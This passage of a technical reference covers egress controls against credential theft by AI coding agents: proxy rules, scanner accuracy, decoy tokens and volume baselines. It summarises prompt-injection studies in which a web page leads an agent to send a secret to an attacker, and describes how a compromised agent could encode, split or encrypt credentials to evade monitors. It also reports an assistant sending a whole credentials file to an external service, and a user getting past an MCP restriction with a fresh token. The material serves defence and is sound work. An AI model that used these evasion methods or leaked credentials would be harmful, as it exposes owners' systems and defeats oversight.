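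When the agent opens an issue on the code host with its token in the `Authorization` header, the proxy forwards the request because both the host and the header are allowed for that token. If the body contains a second copy of the token, the proxy blocks the request because the token isn't allowed there, even though the host is. The allowlist and the path rules in the last section let this theft through.

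If the agent sends the same token to the package registry, the proxy blocks the request. The registry is on the allowlist, but the token isn't permitted in any part of a request to it. A format rule alone would have flagged both this request and the authorised call, and couldn't have told them apart.

The rule should also cover tokens that aren't the agent's own, because a request to the code host with one of these in its `Authorization` header could upload data to someone else's account. The proxy can prevent this by accepting such a request only if the token in that header is the agent's own.

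A harder case is when a coding agent reads a settings file that contains the code-host token. The agent normally includes the contents of a file it reads in its next request to the model provider, so the token goes to a company that has no use for it. This request breaks the rule even though the host is permitted, the model-provider key is correct, and no attacker is involved.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case of this kind that the security company NordLayer found. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a GitLab token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords, a token for an internal human-resources system, and credentials for a business-intelligence service. In 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service. When it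 later worked in a copy of the project without that file, it read all of the computer's environment variables, which appears to be the incident mentioned in the first section. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

NordLayer sells the monitoring product that detected the case, so it has a commercial interest in publicising such leaks. The account still seems plausible, because it only requires an assistant to follow its instructions and read a whole file instead of one line.

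A proxy that blocks every request containing a credential could stop the agent, because model providers' interfaces often expect the client to resend the conversation at each step. Once a credential is in the conversation, every later request may contain it. A proxy that only raised alerts might raise hundreds for a single file. It would be better to replace the credential with a placeholder, forward the rest of the request, and alert the owner once per credential and session. The agent may then be unable to use a token it was supposed to read, but the owner can let the agent's tools supply the token without showing it to the model.

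Some products already implement part of this rule. Oktsec's *Per-Agent Egress Control* describes a proxy that gives each agent its own permitted hosts and can block any request in which its scanner finds a credential. The scanner matches general categories of credential, not a list of the agent's own. Blocking every credential would suit an agent whose legitimate requests contain none, but other agents need exceptions for their normal authentication. The agent identifies itself through a header that it supplies, and requests without the header fall back to the global rules. Identifying the agent by its network or container would be safer if it might be compromised.

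Even a complete set of rules can't stop the misuse of a credential at its proper destination. A compromised agent could delete a repository with a correctly placed token. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) argues that content matching is not designed for hijacked agents that act through legitimate encrypted services, and that the important question is whether the agent should have acted at all. In a milder example from TechRadar's article, a company's MCP connection appeared to stop an assistant from reading internal Confluence pages, so an employee asked whether a new API token would work instead, and it did. The assistant would have been sending a Confluence token to Confluence, which a credential-and-destination rule would normally permit.

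### How accurate the scanners are

Most published tests of secret scanners use source code. Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on 818 public code repositories containing 15,084 labelled secrets, and five of the scanners had precision below 7%. Scanners have changed since then, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. The table compares some of its results with newer ones.

| Study | Material | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
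|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues | Source code | GitHub's scanner | 75% | 36% |
| | | Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| | | TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
| *IssueGuard* | Issue reports | Its own classifier | 92% | 93% |
| | | TruffleHog | 55% | 94% |
| | | Gitleaks | 49% | 90% |
| Gorijala, *SecretSifter* | JavaScript from live websites | SecretSifter | 87% | 80% |
| | | TruffleHog | 90% | 36% |
| | | SecretFinder | 4% | 32% |
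| de Bourcy and colleagues | Source code | Privacy Filter | 75% | 97% |

TruffleHog's precision ranges from 6% to 90% across these studies, and its recall from 36% to 94%. The studies used different versions and settings, but the material they scanned probably matters at least as much. Mishra found that one scanner had the fewest false positives on artificial text and a different one had the fewest on 292,527 lines of real code. A scanner's score on one collection is therefore a poor guide to how well it will perform on an agent's requests.

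Gorijala's tests are closer to network traffic, although they cover what websites send to browsers rather than what agents send. SecretFinder found 63 values but produced 1,402 false alarms, mostly because its general patterns matched identifiers and the hashes that build tools add to file names. SecretSifter had the best balance of precision and recall, but Gorijala developed it and tested it on applications from a single organisation, whose credential types had influenced its design. In addition, 40 of the 198 values in the test were identifiers that aren't secret on their own.

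When Gorijala gave four of the other scanners six extra rules for that organisation's formats, the strongest of them did about as well as SecretSifter on credentials in plain text. This suggests that owners can gain a lot by writing rules for the credentials their own agents use. Rules still have limits. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026), a companion study, found that nine scanners together missed 27 of 194 credentials (13.9%), which turned up only through manual analysis.

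Researchers have few public datasets for testing credential detectors. CredData and SecretBench both contain credentials from source code, but neither contains outbound web requests. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) calls CredData the only public benchmark of this kind, although Basak and colleagues had already used SecretBench.

The closest evidence on live agents comes from Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a check that uses format patterns and entropy thresholds to find credentials in prompts before the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code send them. Over hundreds of thousands of sessions, it flagged 212 different strings, of which 206 were real credentials. This precision of 97.2% is encouraging for a simple method, but the researchers don't report recall, so the check could have missed many credentials. It also read prompts from users,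 not the requests that the agents' tools made.

### Why rare leaks produce mostly false alarms

False alarms can far outnumber real leaks. Suppose a company's agents send 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 leak a credential. A scanner that detects 90% of leaks and has a false positive rate of 0.1% would catch about 9 leaks a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

- It detects 9 of the 10 leaks.
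- It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless requests, or about 1,000.
- Its precision is 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9%.

If each alert took two minutes to review, the company would need about 34 hours of work a day to find nine leaks. To make half of the alerts real, it would have to cut the false positive rate by a factor of roughly 110, to about 9 in a million. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add only one real alert a day and leave precision at about 1%.

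The 0.1% rate holds only if the scanner ignores legitimate authentication. If 600,000 of the requests carried a correctly placed token and the scanner flagged every token, it would produce at least 600,000 false alarms. The destination rule prevents these by permitting each token in its normal place.

Exact comparison then removes most of the remaining thousand, since hashes and random identifiers won't match the agent's real credentials. The remaining false alarms would come mainly from outdated rules, such as when a provider moves its service to a new host. Suppose there are three of these a day, and that seven of the ten leaks contain a listed credential in its original form. The proxy would then raise ten alerts, seven of them real, for a precision of 70%. With these invented figures, exact comparison makes the alerts manageable but misses two leaks that the broader scanner would have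 found.

The company can run both and treat their results differently. It can also reduce the broader scanner's load by checking candidates for a valid checksum and grouping repeated alerts about the same string. Uber's figures suggest that a false positive rate well below 0.1% is possible for prompts. Li and colleagues counted six false positives in hundreds of thousands of sessions, which is fewer than one per 10,000, although they counted each string only once however often it appeared.

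### When to block and when to alert

Li and colleagues at Uber at first relied on a system that reviewed agents' activity after the fact. It detected hundreds of exposed credentials, but many had already left the company, and there were too many alerts for people to review. The team therefore added the check that scans prompts and can block them before they are sent. Their whole detection system also covers other attacks, and analysts judged 49% of the alerts they received from it to be false. Another 17% were real but harmless, mostly from the company's own security tests.

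Blocking has its own cost, because a false positive interrupts legitimate work. How readily the proxy should block depends on how strong the evidence is:

| What the proxy finds | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A listed credential at the wrong host or in the wrong part | Block and alert |
| A listed credential in text for the model provider | Replace it, forward the request and alert once |
| An unlisted token with a valid prefix and checksum, outside its normal place | Block, and let the owner approve exceptions such as test data |
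| A match on format alone, or a classifier's judgement | Alert, or hold the request for approval if a delay is acceptable |
| High entropy alone | Record it for later investigation |

Owners can run a new rule in alert-only mode at first, as NVIDIA recommends for OpenShell. The exception is a private key with no permitted destination, because blocking it from the first day should interrupt almost no legitimate work, and waiting for evidence could allow the key to be stolen.

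An agent whose request is blocked may try another method, as agents often do when a command fails, and a compromised agent may try to send the credential in a form the proxy doesn't recognise. After a confirmed match on a listed credential, the safest course is therefore to pause the agent and replace the credential, even though the proxy blocked the request.

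## Credentials that are altered or split, and decoys that reveal theft

The rules in the last section search each request for a credential in a known form. They miss altered credentials and those the agent splits across several requests, because no single request then contains enough of the credential to recognise. Searching for exact copies of the agent's own credentials has the same limit, since an altered copy no longer matches.

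Harmless traffic also contains altered text, such as the line breaks in a private key. Web clients replace some characters in a URL with codes and compress large request bodies. Basic authentication, a long-established way to log in over HTTP, sends the user name and password in Base64.

### Decoding before matching

The proxy first separates a request into its values, such as the fields of a JSON body. It then decodes any value that could be encoded and searches both the original and the decoded text. The decoded text may itself be encoded, so the proxy repeats the decoding and search up to a fixed depth. In the running example, a Base64 copy of the 40-byte token is 56 characters long and matches nothing on the owner's list, but one round of decoding restores the token.

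The proxy needs limits on depth and size because each round takes time and a small compressed body can expand into a very large one. The delay can be tiny for short text. Waldrep's *Pipelock* (2026), the documentation for an open-source egress proxy for agents, reports about 40 microseconds per URL.

Decoding can also cause false alarms. Much ordinary text is valid in some encoding (the word `repo` is valid Base64), so the proxy decodes many values that nobody encoded. The meaningless results could occasionally fit a loose format rule but would almost never match a listed credential, so decoding works best with exact comparison.

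*Caught in the Act(ivation)* gives some idea of how text matching performs without this step. The researchers gave Qwen-7B, an open model, both harmless prompts and prompts that tried to extract credentials. They compared a probe that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) before it writes anything with four detectors that read its output.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 | False positive rate |
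|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | 0.73 | 0.51 | 8% |
| Approximate text match | 0.80 | 0.62 | 11% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.90 | 0.79 | 9% |
| LlamaGuard, a safety classifier | 0.85 | 0.73 | 18% |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.998 | 0.990 | 1.5% |

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is the best score. The text detectors did worse when the model encoded, paraphrased or otherwise altered the credential. The paper describes no decoding step for them, so a proxy that decodes common formats should do better on encoded credentials, though not on paraphrased ones. The 8% for exact matching is surprisingly high, perhaps because some of the harmless prompts involved legitimate use of credentials.

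The probe did much better, but it needs access to the model's internals, which an owner who rents a model through an API doesn't have. The researchers also knew where the credentials were in each prompt, and they warn against treating the scores as a guarantee for real deployments.

### Searching a whole session

To find a credential that no single request contains, the proxy has to combine requests. Waldrep, in *One request looks clean. Five requests leak your AWS key*, describes how Pipelock does this:

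1. The proxy assigns each request to a session, which it identifies by the agent's name and network address.
2. It adds the text of the request to a buffer that holds up to 64 KB from the last five minutes. The names of query parameters go into a separate buffer.
3. Before forwarding the request, it searches the joined text with its usual credential patterns.
4. If the new text completes a credential, it blocks the request.

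The proxy stops only the last piece of the credential, although Waldrep writes that nothing leaves the proxy. The attacker already has the earlier pieces and might be able to guess a short missing part, so the owner should still replace the credential.

The buffers use little memory, about 66 MB for 1,000 simultaneous sessions. The added delay could matter more, because the proxy searches the whole buffer again each time the agent sends anything, and a full buffer is about 230 times as long as the 285-byte example request. The proxy could avoid most of this work by searching only the new text and just enough of the earlier text to contain the start of the longest credential.

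A fixed-size buffer also works poorly for some agents. When a coding agent resends its conversation to the model provider, the request can exceed 64 KB and push out everything before it. A separate buffer for the model provider would prevent this. Waldrep acknowledges other gaps: the search doesn't decode the joined text, the buffer drops anything older than five minutes, and the proxy can't connect sessions from different addresses. A longer window would catch slower leaks but use more memory.

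Joining also fails if other values in the requests fall between the pieces. A proxy that knows the agent's credentials could instead search for fragments of them and record how much of each credential has left. The right fragment length is hard to choose. In a million characters of random letters and digits, a search for every four-character fragment of a random 40-character token would find about 2.5 matches by chance. A search for eight-character fragments would almost never match by chance, but it would miss shorter pieces.

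### Entropy budgets

A proxy can also limit how much random-looking data a session sends, even if it doesn't recognise the data. Pipelock adds up the entropy of each session's outbound text and responds when the total exceeds 4,096 bits in five minutes. Waldrep describes this as roughly 500 characters of random data, which is right for random bytes at 8 bits each. Random Base64 text has at most 6 bits per character, so the limit would allow about 680 characters of it.

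By the entropy formula, a 40-character API token can score at most 40 × log₂(40), or about 213 bits, which is 5% of this budget. The 1.7 KB private key would score about 10,000 bits and exceed the budget at once. An entropy budget therefore helps against bulk theft and large keys, but a compromised agent could send the code-host token without coming near the limit.

Harmless traffic could often exceed the limit. Fewer than 30 commit hashes would use it up. English prose scores about 4 bits per character, so about 1,000 characters would do the same if the proxy counted all text. Waldrep says that normal agent traffic stays well below the limit, but this seems unlikely for a coding agent that sends source files to its model provider. He acknowledges that code and login tokens can trigger it, and says that the default response is therefore a warning. His sample configuration blocks the request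 instead, so owners should check this setting.

The budget would be more useful if it counted only high-entropy strings that the proxy can't trace to a known source. The proxy could exclude the project's known commit hashes, checksums published by the package registry, and identifiers that a server issued earlier in the session. Maintaining those lists takes memory and work, and harmless traffic will still contain some strings that the proxy can't trace.

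If the agent encrypts a credential with a key the proxy doesn't have, none of these methods can recover it. Decoding the data or joining requests produces only more random-looking bytes. The proxy can still check the destination, the size and the entropy. According to a copy of Pipelock's documentation on Glama, a software directory, the default mode logs encrypted data in a URL if the entropy check flags it, but doesn't block it. The strict mode relies on an allowlist instead. Short encrypted values look much like the signatures and session identifiers in normal requests, so blocking them all would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

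### What "Silent Egress" measured

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, tested both ordinary and split exfiltration with an agent that ran on one model, qwen2.5:7b, which is small by current standards at 7 billion parameters. They placed a secret in the agent's context and asked it to summarise a web page. The system fetched the page automatically, and the page contained instructions to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled.

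They tested the instruction in the page's title, description, body and link text. They also compared direct links with redirects, and theft in one request with theft in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

The agent contacted the server in 423 runs (88.1%). In 95% of these successful attacks, its reply to the user looked harmless, so a monitor that read only the replies would have missed nearly all the attacks. This is good evidence for inspecting what the agent sends.

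| | Secret in one request | Secret split into four pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent contacted the server | 238 of 240 | 185 of 240 |
| Share of runs counted as a leak in the first request | 0.967 | 0.263 |
| Share counted as a leak in the first three requests | 0.967 | 0.158 |

Splitting reduced the measured leakage in the first request by 73%, but it also made the attack fail more often. Lan and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions competed with the rest of the page for the model's attention, and that each extra step gave the model another chance to make a mistake.

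The leakage figures for split attacks are hard to interpret. The last row can't be correct as defined, because any leak in the first request is also a leak in the first three, so the share can't fall. The definition counts any fragment of the secret as a leak, yet of the 185 runs in which the agent contacted the server, only about 63 leaked part of the secret in the first request. Either most of the split attacks began by sending the wrong data, or the measurement failed to detect the pieces. In either case, the figures don't show that the whole secret got out unnoticed.

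The paper defines a completion rate, the share of runs in which all the pieces arrived, but reports no value for it. In its worked example, the four pieces cover only 16 of the key's 20 characters.

The attack probably succeeded more often than it would against many current agents, because the secret was in plain view and the agent's standing instructions covered little more than how to call tools. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but they tested only one model. In the tests described earlier, Niu and colleagues found lower and widely varying success rates on newer models, although the tasks were different.

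### Which filters the study tested

The researchers then tested defences against the simplest attack, which put the instruction in the page body, used a direct link and sent the secret in one request. They ran each condition 30 times.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt to send | Runs in which the request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the agent's standing instructions | 20 | 20 |
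| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and tags | 17 | 17 |
| Allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| "Redirect" rule | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

The allowlist produced the clearest result, blocking all 30 attempts. The researchers deliberately chose a destination outside the list, so this doesn't show what happens when an attacker uses a permitted service. Written warnings helped somewhat, but the agent still sent the secret in more than half of the runs. The difference between 20 and 17 runs could easily be chance.

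The entropy filter's perfect score doesn't show whether it can detect stolen credentials, because the agent never tried to send anything while the filter was on. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when it is monitored, but they don't describe any way for the model to know about the filter. The filter might also have missed the secret if the agent had tried to send it, because it blocked only values above 4.0 bits per character, and the key in the paper's worked example scores about 3.85.

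These runs used direct links, so they did little to test how well the "redirect" rule handles redirects. The rule blocked suspicious domains, numerical addresses and any path containing certain words, including "collect". The test server's own path was `/collect`, so the rule would have blocked it on any domain, but an attacker could choose a different name.

The keyword filter blocked all seven attempts made while it was on. It searched for words such as "secret" and "api_key", and the example key contains both, which real keys rarely do. The drop from 30 attempts to seven is unexplained, since the filter acts only after the model has written a request. The paper suggests that attempts were rare because the model sometimes encoded the secret, but encoded secrets that passed the filter should have reached the server, and none did.

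Lan and colleagues also report a false positive rate of zero, because the agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with harmless pages. This shows that the malicious instructions caused the leaks, but not how often a filter would flag the varied requests that agents send in normal work.

The researchers' claim that splitting a secret gets it past simple inspection is plausible given how single-request rules work, but they didn't test a split secret against any of these filters. They recommend correlating requests across a session. They also propose marking text from the web as untrusted and tracking which tool calls it influences. In principle, this tracking would flag even a harmless-looking piece of a key, but they didn't build it.

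### Adding up small leaks

Another approach estimates how much each message reveals about a secret and adds up the estimates. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* tested this on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each. In each conversation, four to eight turns leaked a little information about the secret. A trained model scored each turn in bits, and the system blocked the reply when the total reached 10 bits.

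The cumulative score detected 90% of the attacks, at about the ninth turn. Exact matching detected none, a check for decoy credentials detected 6%, and LlamaGuard, which judged each turn separately, detected 12%. The cumulative score's result is encouraging for the general idea, but with only 50 conversations, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%.

The method scores any one turn at no more than log₂(17), or about 4.09 bits. Two turns can't reach the 10-bit budget, so the system needs at least three turns to block anything and can't catch a whole key sent in one. Most of the attacks it missed leaked early and ended before the total reached the budget. Starting a new session resets the total unless the system stores it.

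The ten-bit budget appears strict, at under 5% of the roughly 214 bits in 36 random letters and digits, but the score estimates only a lower bound on what has leaked. The paper reports no false blocks, but every conversation in the set contained an attack, so the test doesn't show whether small errors would eventually use up the budget in a long, harmless session.

The study excluded credentials in tool-call arguments, which is its main limitation for network monitoring. Agents usually make web requests through tool calls, so the results don't show how well the score would work on HTTP traffic. The paper calls this a severe blind spot and recommends applying the same checks to tool calls before they run.

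### A benchmark for egress tools

Most agent security benchmarks test whether the model resists an attack. Waldrep's *We built a test corpus for AI agent egress security tools* describes agent-egress-bench, which tests whether a network control stops the attack after the model has failed. The benchmark gives a tool one case at a time and records whether the tool blocks or allows it. It marks a case as not applicable, rather than as a failure, if the tool doesn't support that kind of traffic.

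The first version, released in March 2026, had 72 cases, of which 56 were attacks and 16 were harmless requests. By May, Waldrep had expanded it to 151 cases in 17 categories, with 37 harmless cases. The categories include encoded credentials and multi-step theft, as well as attacks that this reference doesn't cover, such as malicious tool descriptions.

Waldrep reports in *I published my benchmark scores. Your turn* that Pipelock 2.1.2 stopped 96.2% of the applicable attacks and 89.4% of the full set, with no false positives. It did worst on request bodies, where it scored 50%. The four cases it missed there contained credentials encoded more than once, and the scanner removed only the first layer. Pipelock had reached version 3.7.0 by October 2026, so these scores may not describe the current product.

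Waldrep wrote both the benchmark and the tool, and nobody else had submitted results when he published these. Pipelock's documentation calls the benchmark independent, which is misleading. The benchmark's cases are public, however, so other people can check the results or test their own tools.

The false positive result is also weaker than it looks. Even if the 37 harmless cases were a random sample of ordinary traffic, zero false positives would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%. As the last section showed, even a far lower rate can produce so many false alarms that real leaks are hard to find among them.

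### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a planted credential with no legitimate use. For example, the owner might create an extra token at the code host, give it no permissions and leave it in a settings file on the agent's machine. None of the agent's tools need this token. If someone presents it to the code host, it probably came from that file, and the code host can alert the owner.

An alert at the issuer doesn't depend on how the decoy token travelled. The agent might have encoded, split or encrypted the token, or revealed it in a chat, but the thief has to restore the original value to use it. If each agent has its own decoy, the alert also shows which agent leaked it. The issuer has to support such alerts, or at least give the owner a log of failed and successful logins.

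The main disadvantage of decoys is that the alert comes only when someone tries one, and a thief may use a real credential first. After an alert, the owner should replace every credential the agent could reach, because the thief may have taken others too. An uncompromised agent could also trigger the alert by trying the decoy after its normal token fails, which is still worth investigating.

A proxy can also search for decoys, as Pipelock does, and may be able to block the theft. But it then has to recognise the text, so all the limits described above apply. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, text matching for decoys found every leak in a small set of scenarios, but only 30% of attacks in a broader test of single prompts. It had no false positives in that test and added about 2 milliseconds. A real proxy needs to treat requests to the model provider separately, because they will contain any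 decoy in a file the agent reads, even when nothing has been stolen.

The paper gives a simple formula for the chance of catching a thief who takes one credential. Suppose there are m real credentials and k decoys, and the thief chooses at random. The chance of choosing a decoy is k/(m + k). If the detector misses a stolen decoy with probability β, then:

P(detection) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

The agent in the running example holds three real credentials. With three decoys and a miss rate (β) of 1%, the chance of detecting a theft is 3/6 × 0.99, or 49.5%. Each additional decoy raises the chance by less. Ignoring misses, nine decoys would give 75%, and 27 would give 90%. When the alert comes from the issuer, β includes the chance that the thief never tries the stolen decoy.

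A thief who takes more credentials is easier to catch. If there are three real credentials and three decoys, a thief who takes two at random has an 80% chance of taking at least one decoy, and one who takes three has a 95% chance. Malware that copies everything it finds, as the malicious Nx packages tried to do, would take all of them.

The formula fails if the thief can tell which credentials are real. The agent's configuration may show which token its tools use, and an attacker who steers the agent could request that one. The chance of detection could then fall close to zero, however many decoys there are. A made-up token may also be recognizable by an invalid checksum or an unusual mix of characters, so the researchers generated theirs from the character patterns of real credentials. A real token with no permissions avoids this problem because the issuer creates it in the normal format.

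Decoys are much more effective when the agent can't see real credentials. In the paper's prototype, the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials, and only decoys appear in the text the model reads. If the files the agent can open also contain no real credentials, any credential the thief takes from the agent is a decoy, so m is zero and the formula gives 1 − β.

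## Monitoring how much each agent sends

If a compromised agent encrypts a credential, the proxy can't recognise the text, but sending it still adds to the agent's traffic. Volume monitoring detects such increases by comparing how much an agent sends with its baseline, the record of its normal traffic. A simple version works without TLS interception, so it can cover destinations that the owner has exempted from decryption.

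Credential theft is hard to detect by volume because credentials are tiny and agents send a lot of data. The smallest theft a monitor can detect depends mostly on how narrowly the owner defines normal traffic.

### Defining a spike

A spike is a period in which an agent sends much more than expected. To turn this definition into a rule, the owner has to decide what to count, over what period, and what to compare the count with.

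Counting bytes suits large thefts. Counting requests works better when data leaves in many small pieces, because each piece adds a request but few bytes. Counting new destinations can catch even a tiny theft, since a single request to an unfamiliar host is enough to trigger an alert. A strict allowlist already blocks unknown hosts, but the owner can also alert on new destinations within a permitted host, such as a repository the agent has never written to.

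The ratio of bytes sent to bytes received is useful because it depends less on how busy the agent is than the number of bytes sent does. An agent that does twice as much of the same work should send and receive about twice as much, whereas uploading stolen files mainly increases the bytes sent.

A short window, such as ten minutes, makes a burst stand out because it contains less harmless traffic. A longer window can reveal slow theft, but detection comes later. The time of day can matter too. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) examined bulk data theft in logs from cloud databases and a network. At first, none of the detection systems that kept alerts to a manageable number caught any of three kinds of bulk transfer. Adding volume baselines fixed this, but the baselines had to account for the hour. Otherwise, nightly backups caused false alerts and made the traffic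 look so variable that real spikes were hidden. Agents that run scheduled jobs would probably cause the same problem.

A monitor can compare an agent's traffic with the agent's own past traffic, with that of similar agents on the same day, or with earlier runs of the same type of task. Comparing similar agents avoids many alerts at once when something changes for all of them, such as an update that makes every model call longer. But it can hide an attack that compromises them all at once, as a malicious package might. Comparing tasks of the same type makes sense if some agents fix spelling mistakes and others rewrite whole programs. The system that assigns the work should record the task type, because a compromised agent could choose whichever label allows the most traffic.

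### Three tests for a rise

Suppose that over seven days our coding agent sends 48, 50, 55, 60, 68, 70 and 75 MB. The median, or middle value, is 60 MB. The distances from the median are 12, 10, 5, 0, 8, 10 and 15 MB, and the median of those distances is 10 MB. Statisticians call this the median absolute deviation (MAD). A common alert threshold is:

median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD = 60 + 3 × 1.4826 × 10 ≈ 104 MB

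For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, so the threshold is about three standard deviations above the median.

A median-based threshold detects a large one-day burst soonest, and one unusual day barely changes it. If a harmless 1 GB upload had raised the last day's total from 75 to 1,075 MB, the median and the MAD would not have changed. A threshold of the mean plus three standard deviations would have risen from about 92 MB to about 1,360 MB, so a second 1 GB upload would not have triggered an alert.

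A moving-average check compares an agent's average over a recent period, for example the last seven days, with its usual level. Daily ups and downs partly cancel, so the threshold can be lower, at about 77 MB for this agent if the days are independent. The check can detect a moderate rise that lasts several days, but a one-day burst is harder to detect because it is averaged over the whole week.

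A cumulative-sum test adds up each day's excess over the usual level:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + amount sent today − 60 − 7.5)

The 7.5 MB, about half a standard deviation, allows for ordinary variation. The sum can't fall below zero, so a run of quiet days doesn't leave a negative total that could hide a later theft. With an alert threshold of 75 MB, this test is the quickest to detect small, persistent rises. It resembles the cumulative leakage score in the last section, but it counts bytes instead of estimating how much each message reveals.

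This table compares the three tests, assuming that the agent's harmless traffic is exactly 60 MB every day:

| Extra data sent | Median-based threshold | Seven-day average | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MB on one day | Same day | No alert | No alert |
| 20 MB every day | No alert | Day 6 | Day 6 |
| 15 MB every day | No alert | No alert | Day 10 |
| 5 MB every day | No alert | No alert | No alert |
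| One 1.7 KB private key | No alert | No alert | No alert |

The median-based threshold and the cumulative sum take little computation, so an owner can run both. False alarms limit how sensitive they can be. If daily totals followed a normal distribution, the median-based threshold would raise a false alarm about once every two years for each agent, or more than once a day for a company with 1,000 agents. Real traffic has more extreme days than a normal distribution, so the company would probably get many more false alarms.

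A fixed threshold can miss most of the traffic it is meant to catch. *Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data* (2026) describes a simulated detector for bots that scan industrial systems, with a threshold of three standard deviations above the mean. The detector caught only 2.53% of the bot traffic because the bots spread out their activity. Lowering the threshold raised detection to 90% but also flagged 68.1% of normal traffic. Scanning is different from exfiltration, so these percentages don't apply to agents, but owners face the same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms.

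A baseline also has to change as the agent's work changes. But if it updates every day, a slow theft will gradually become part of it. *Enhancing Anomaly Resilience in Research Networks* (2026) removes outliers from past traffic before using it to forecast normal levels. This should keep a sudden theft out of the baseline, but a gradual rise may contain no outliers. To catch a gradual rise, the owner could also keep an old baseline and compare current traffic with it every month or so.

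### A baseline for each destination

With a threshold of 104 MB, an agent that usually sends 60 MB could send 44 MB more without causing an alert. That is enough for about 26,000 private keys of 1.7 KB each, or more than a million 40-byte tokens.

Separate baselines for each destination narrow this gap, because some destinations normally receive very little. The agent in the running example contacts three. With invented but plausible figures, the thresholds might be:

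| Traffic | Median day | MAD | Alert above | Unnoticed on a median day | Private keys that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All destinations together | 60 MB | 10 MB | 104 MB | 44 MB | 26,000 |
| Model provider | 58 MB | 10 MB | 102 MB | 44 MB | 26,000 |
| Code host | 2 MB | 0.5 MB | 4.2 MB | 2.2 MB | 1,300 |
| Package registry | 50 KB | 10 KB | 94 KB | 44 KB | 26 |

The gap shrinks by a factor of 20 at the code host and 1,000 at the registry, but hardly changes at the model provider. Each extra baseline also adds a test that can raise a false alarm.

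If the proxy decrypts requests, the owner can divide the traffic further. For example, the proxy could count the text of new issues and comments at the code host separately from the code the agent uploads. If an agent normally writes 5 KB of this text a day and its daily total varies little, an added 1.7 KB key would stand out. A 40-byte token would still be too small to notice.

### What Web Tap found

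Borders and Prakash (2004) tested this approach on human web browsing in *Web Tap*. They built a monitor for outbound web traffic to detect spyware and backdoors (programs that let an outsider control a computer) without searching requests for secrets. They recorded the browsing of 30 volunteers for 40 days and used the first week to choose thresholds.

Web Tap could use very low thresholds because people's browsers sent so little data. In more than 99% of cases, a user sent less than 20 KB of request data to a site in a day. Borders and Prakash found that measuring each user's total traffic added nothing useful to the figures for each site, which supports separate baselines for each destination.

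Some of Web Tap's filters measured volume. Others checked for signs that a program was making the requests, such as an unusual request format, requests sent at regular intervals, or activity spread too evenly over the day.

| Filter | Alerts in 40 days | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Request format that no normal browser uses | 240 | 0% |
| Requests on a timer | 118 | 5% |
| Too regular over 8 hours | 132 | 11% |
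| Too regular over 48 hours | 65 | 7% |
| Unusual time of day for the user | 68 | 28% |
| One request over 3 KB | 38 | 34% |
| Over 20 KB to one site in a day | 106 | 32% |
| Over 40 KB to one site in a day | 39 | 15% |
| Over 60 KB to one site in a day | 18 | 0% |

With the 20 KB limit, the filters raised 767 alerts in total, of which an average of 2.3 a day were false alarms, among 30 volunteers. At the same rate, 1,000 users would trigger about 77 false alarms a day. Raising the limit to 60 KB cut the volunteers' false alarms to about 1.5 a day.

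The results are less impressive for finding stolen credentials. Borders and Prakash counted alerts as correct if they came from advertising servers, ordinary file uploads or pages that refreshed on a timer. None of the 767 alerts came from a backdoor, so an investigator looking only for theft by an intruder would have counted them all as false alarms. The 40 days also included the training week, so the thresholds probably look slightly better than they were.

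Borders and Prakash then tested four programs that disguise other communication as web traffic. Web Tap detected two of them immediately because their requests had unusual headers. It detected a third after 80 minutes because the program's requests were too regular, while the 20 KB limit took three hours to detect the same program.

The fourth program was a backdoor that Borders and Prakash wrote to imitate a browser. When it only checked for commands once an hour, the timer filter detected it after 2 hours 10 minutes and a regularity filter after 6 hours 40 minutes. When they used it to steal a 25 KB document and a list of files, the limit on single requests caught it immediately.

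Volume filters therefore worked quickly against the theft of even a small document. But a 1.7 KB private key fits within the 3 KB limit for one request, and a site that normally receives nothing from the user could receive 11 such keys in a day without exceeding 20 KB. That is far less data than 44 MB, but a thief may need only one key.

Borders and Prakash acknowledge that a program can stay below known thresholds, and that traffic resembling that of a frequently used site is hard to tell apart from it. A program can also send more in total by spreading data across several sites, each with its own limit. They suggest adding a limit on each user's total, and giving busy, trusted sites a higher limit so that the rest can have a lower one. Ignoring trusted sites would reduce false alarms but would let data leak through them, much like the allowlist gap described earlier.

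They also recommend setting thresholds low enough that some false alarms still occur, because if a legitimate site sometimes triggers an alert, malicious traffic that imitates it may do the same. They suggest compressing large requests before counting their bytes, which in one case reduced a harmless request from 3.87 KB to 2.07 KB. Data that a thief has already compressed or encrypted would hardly shrink, so it would make up more of the total.

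### Counting only what the proxy can't predict

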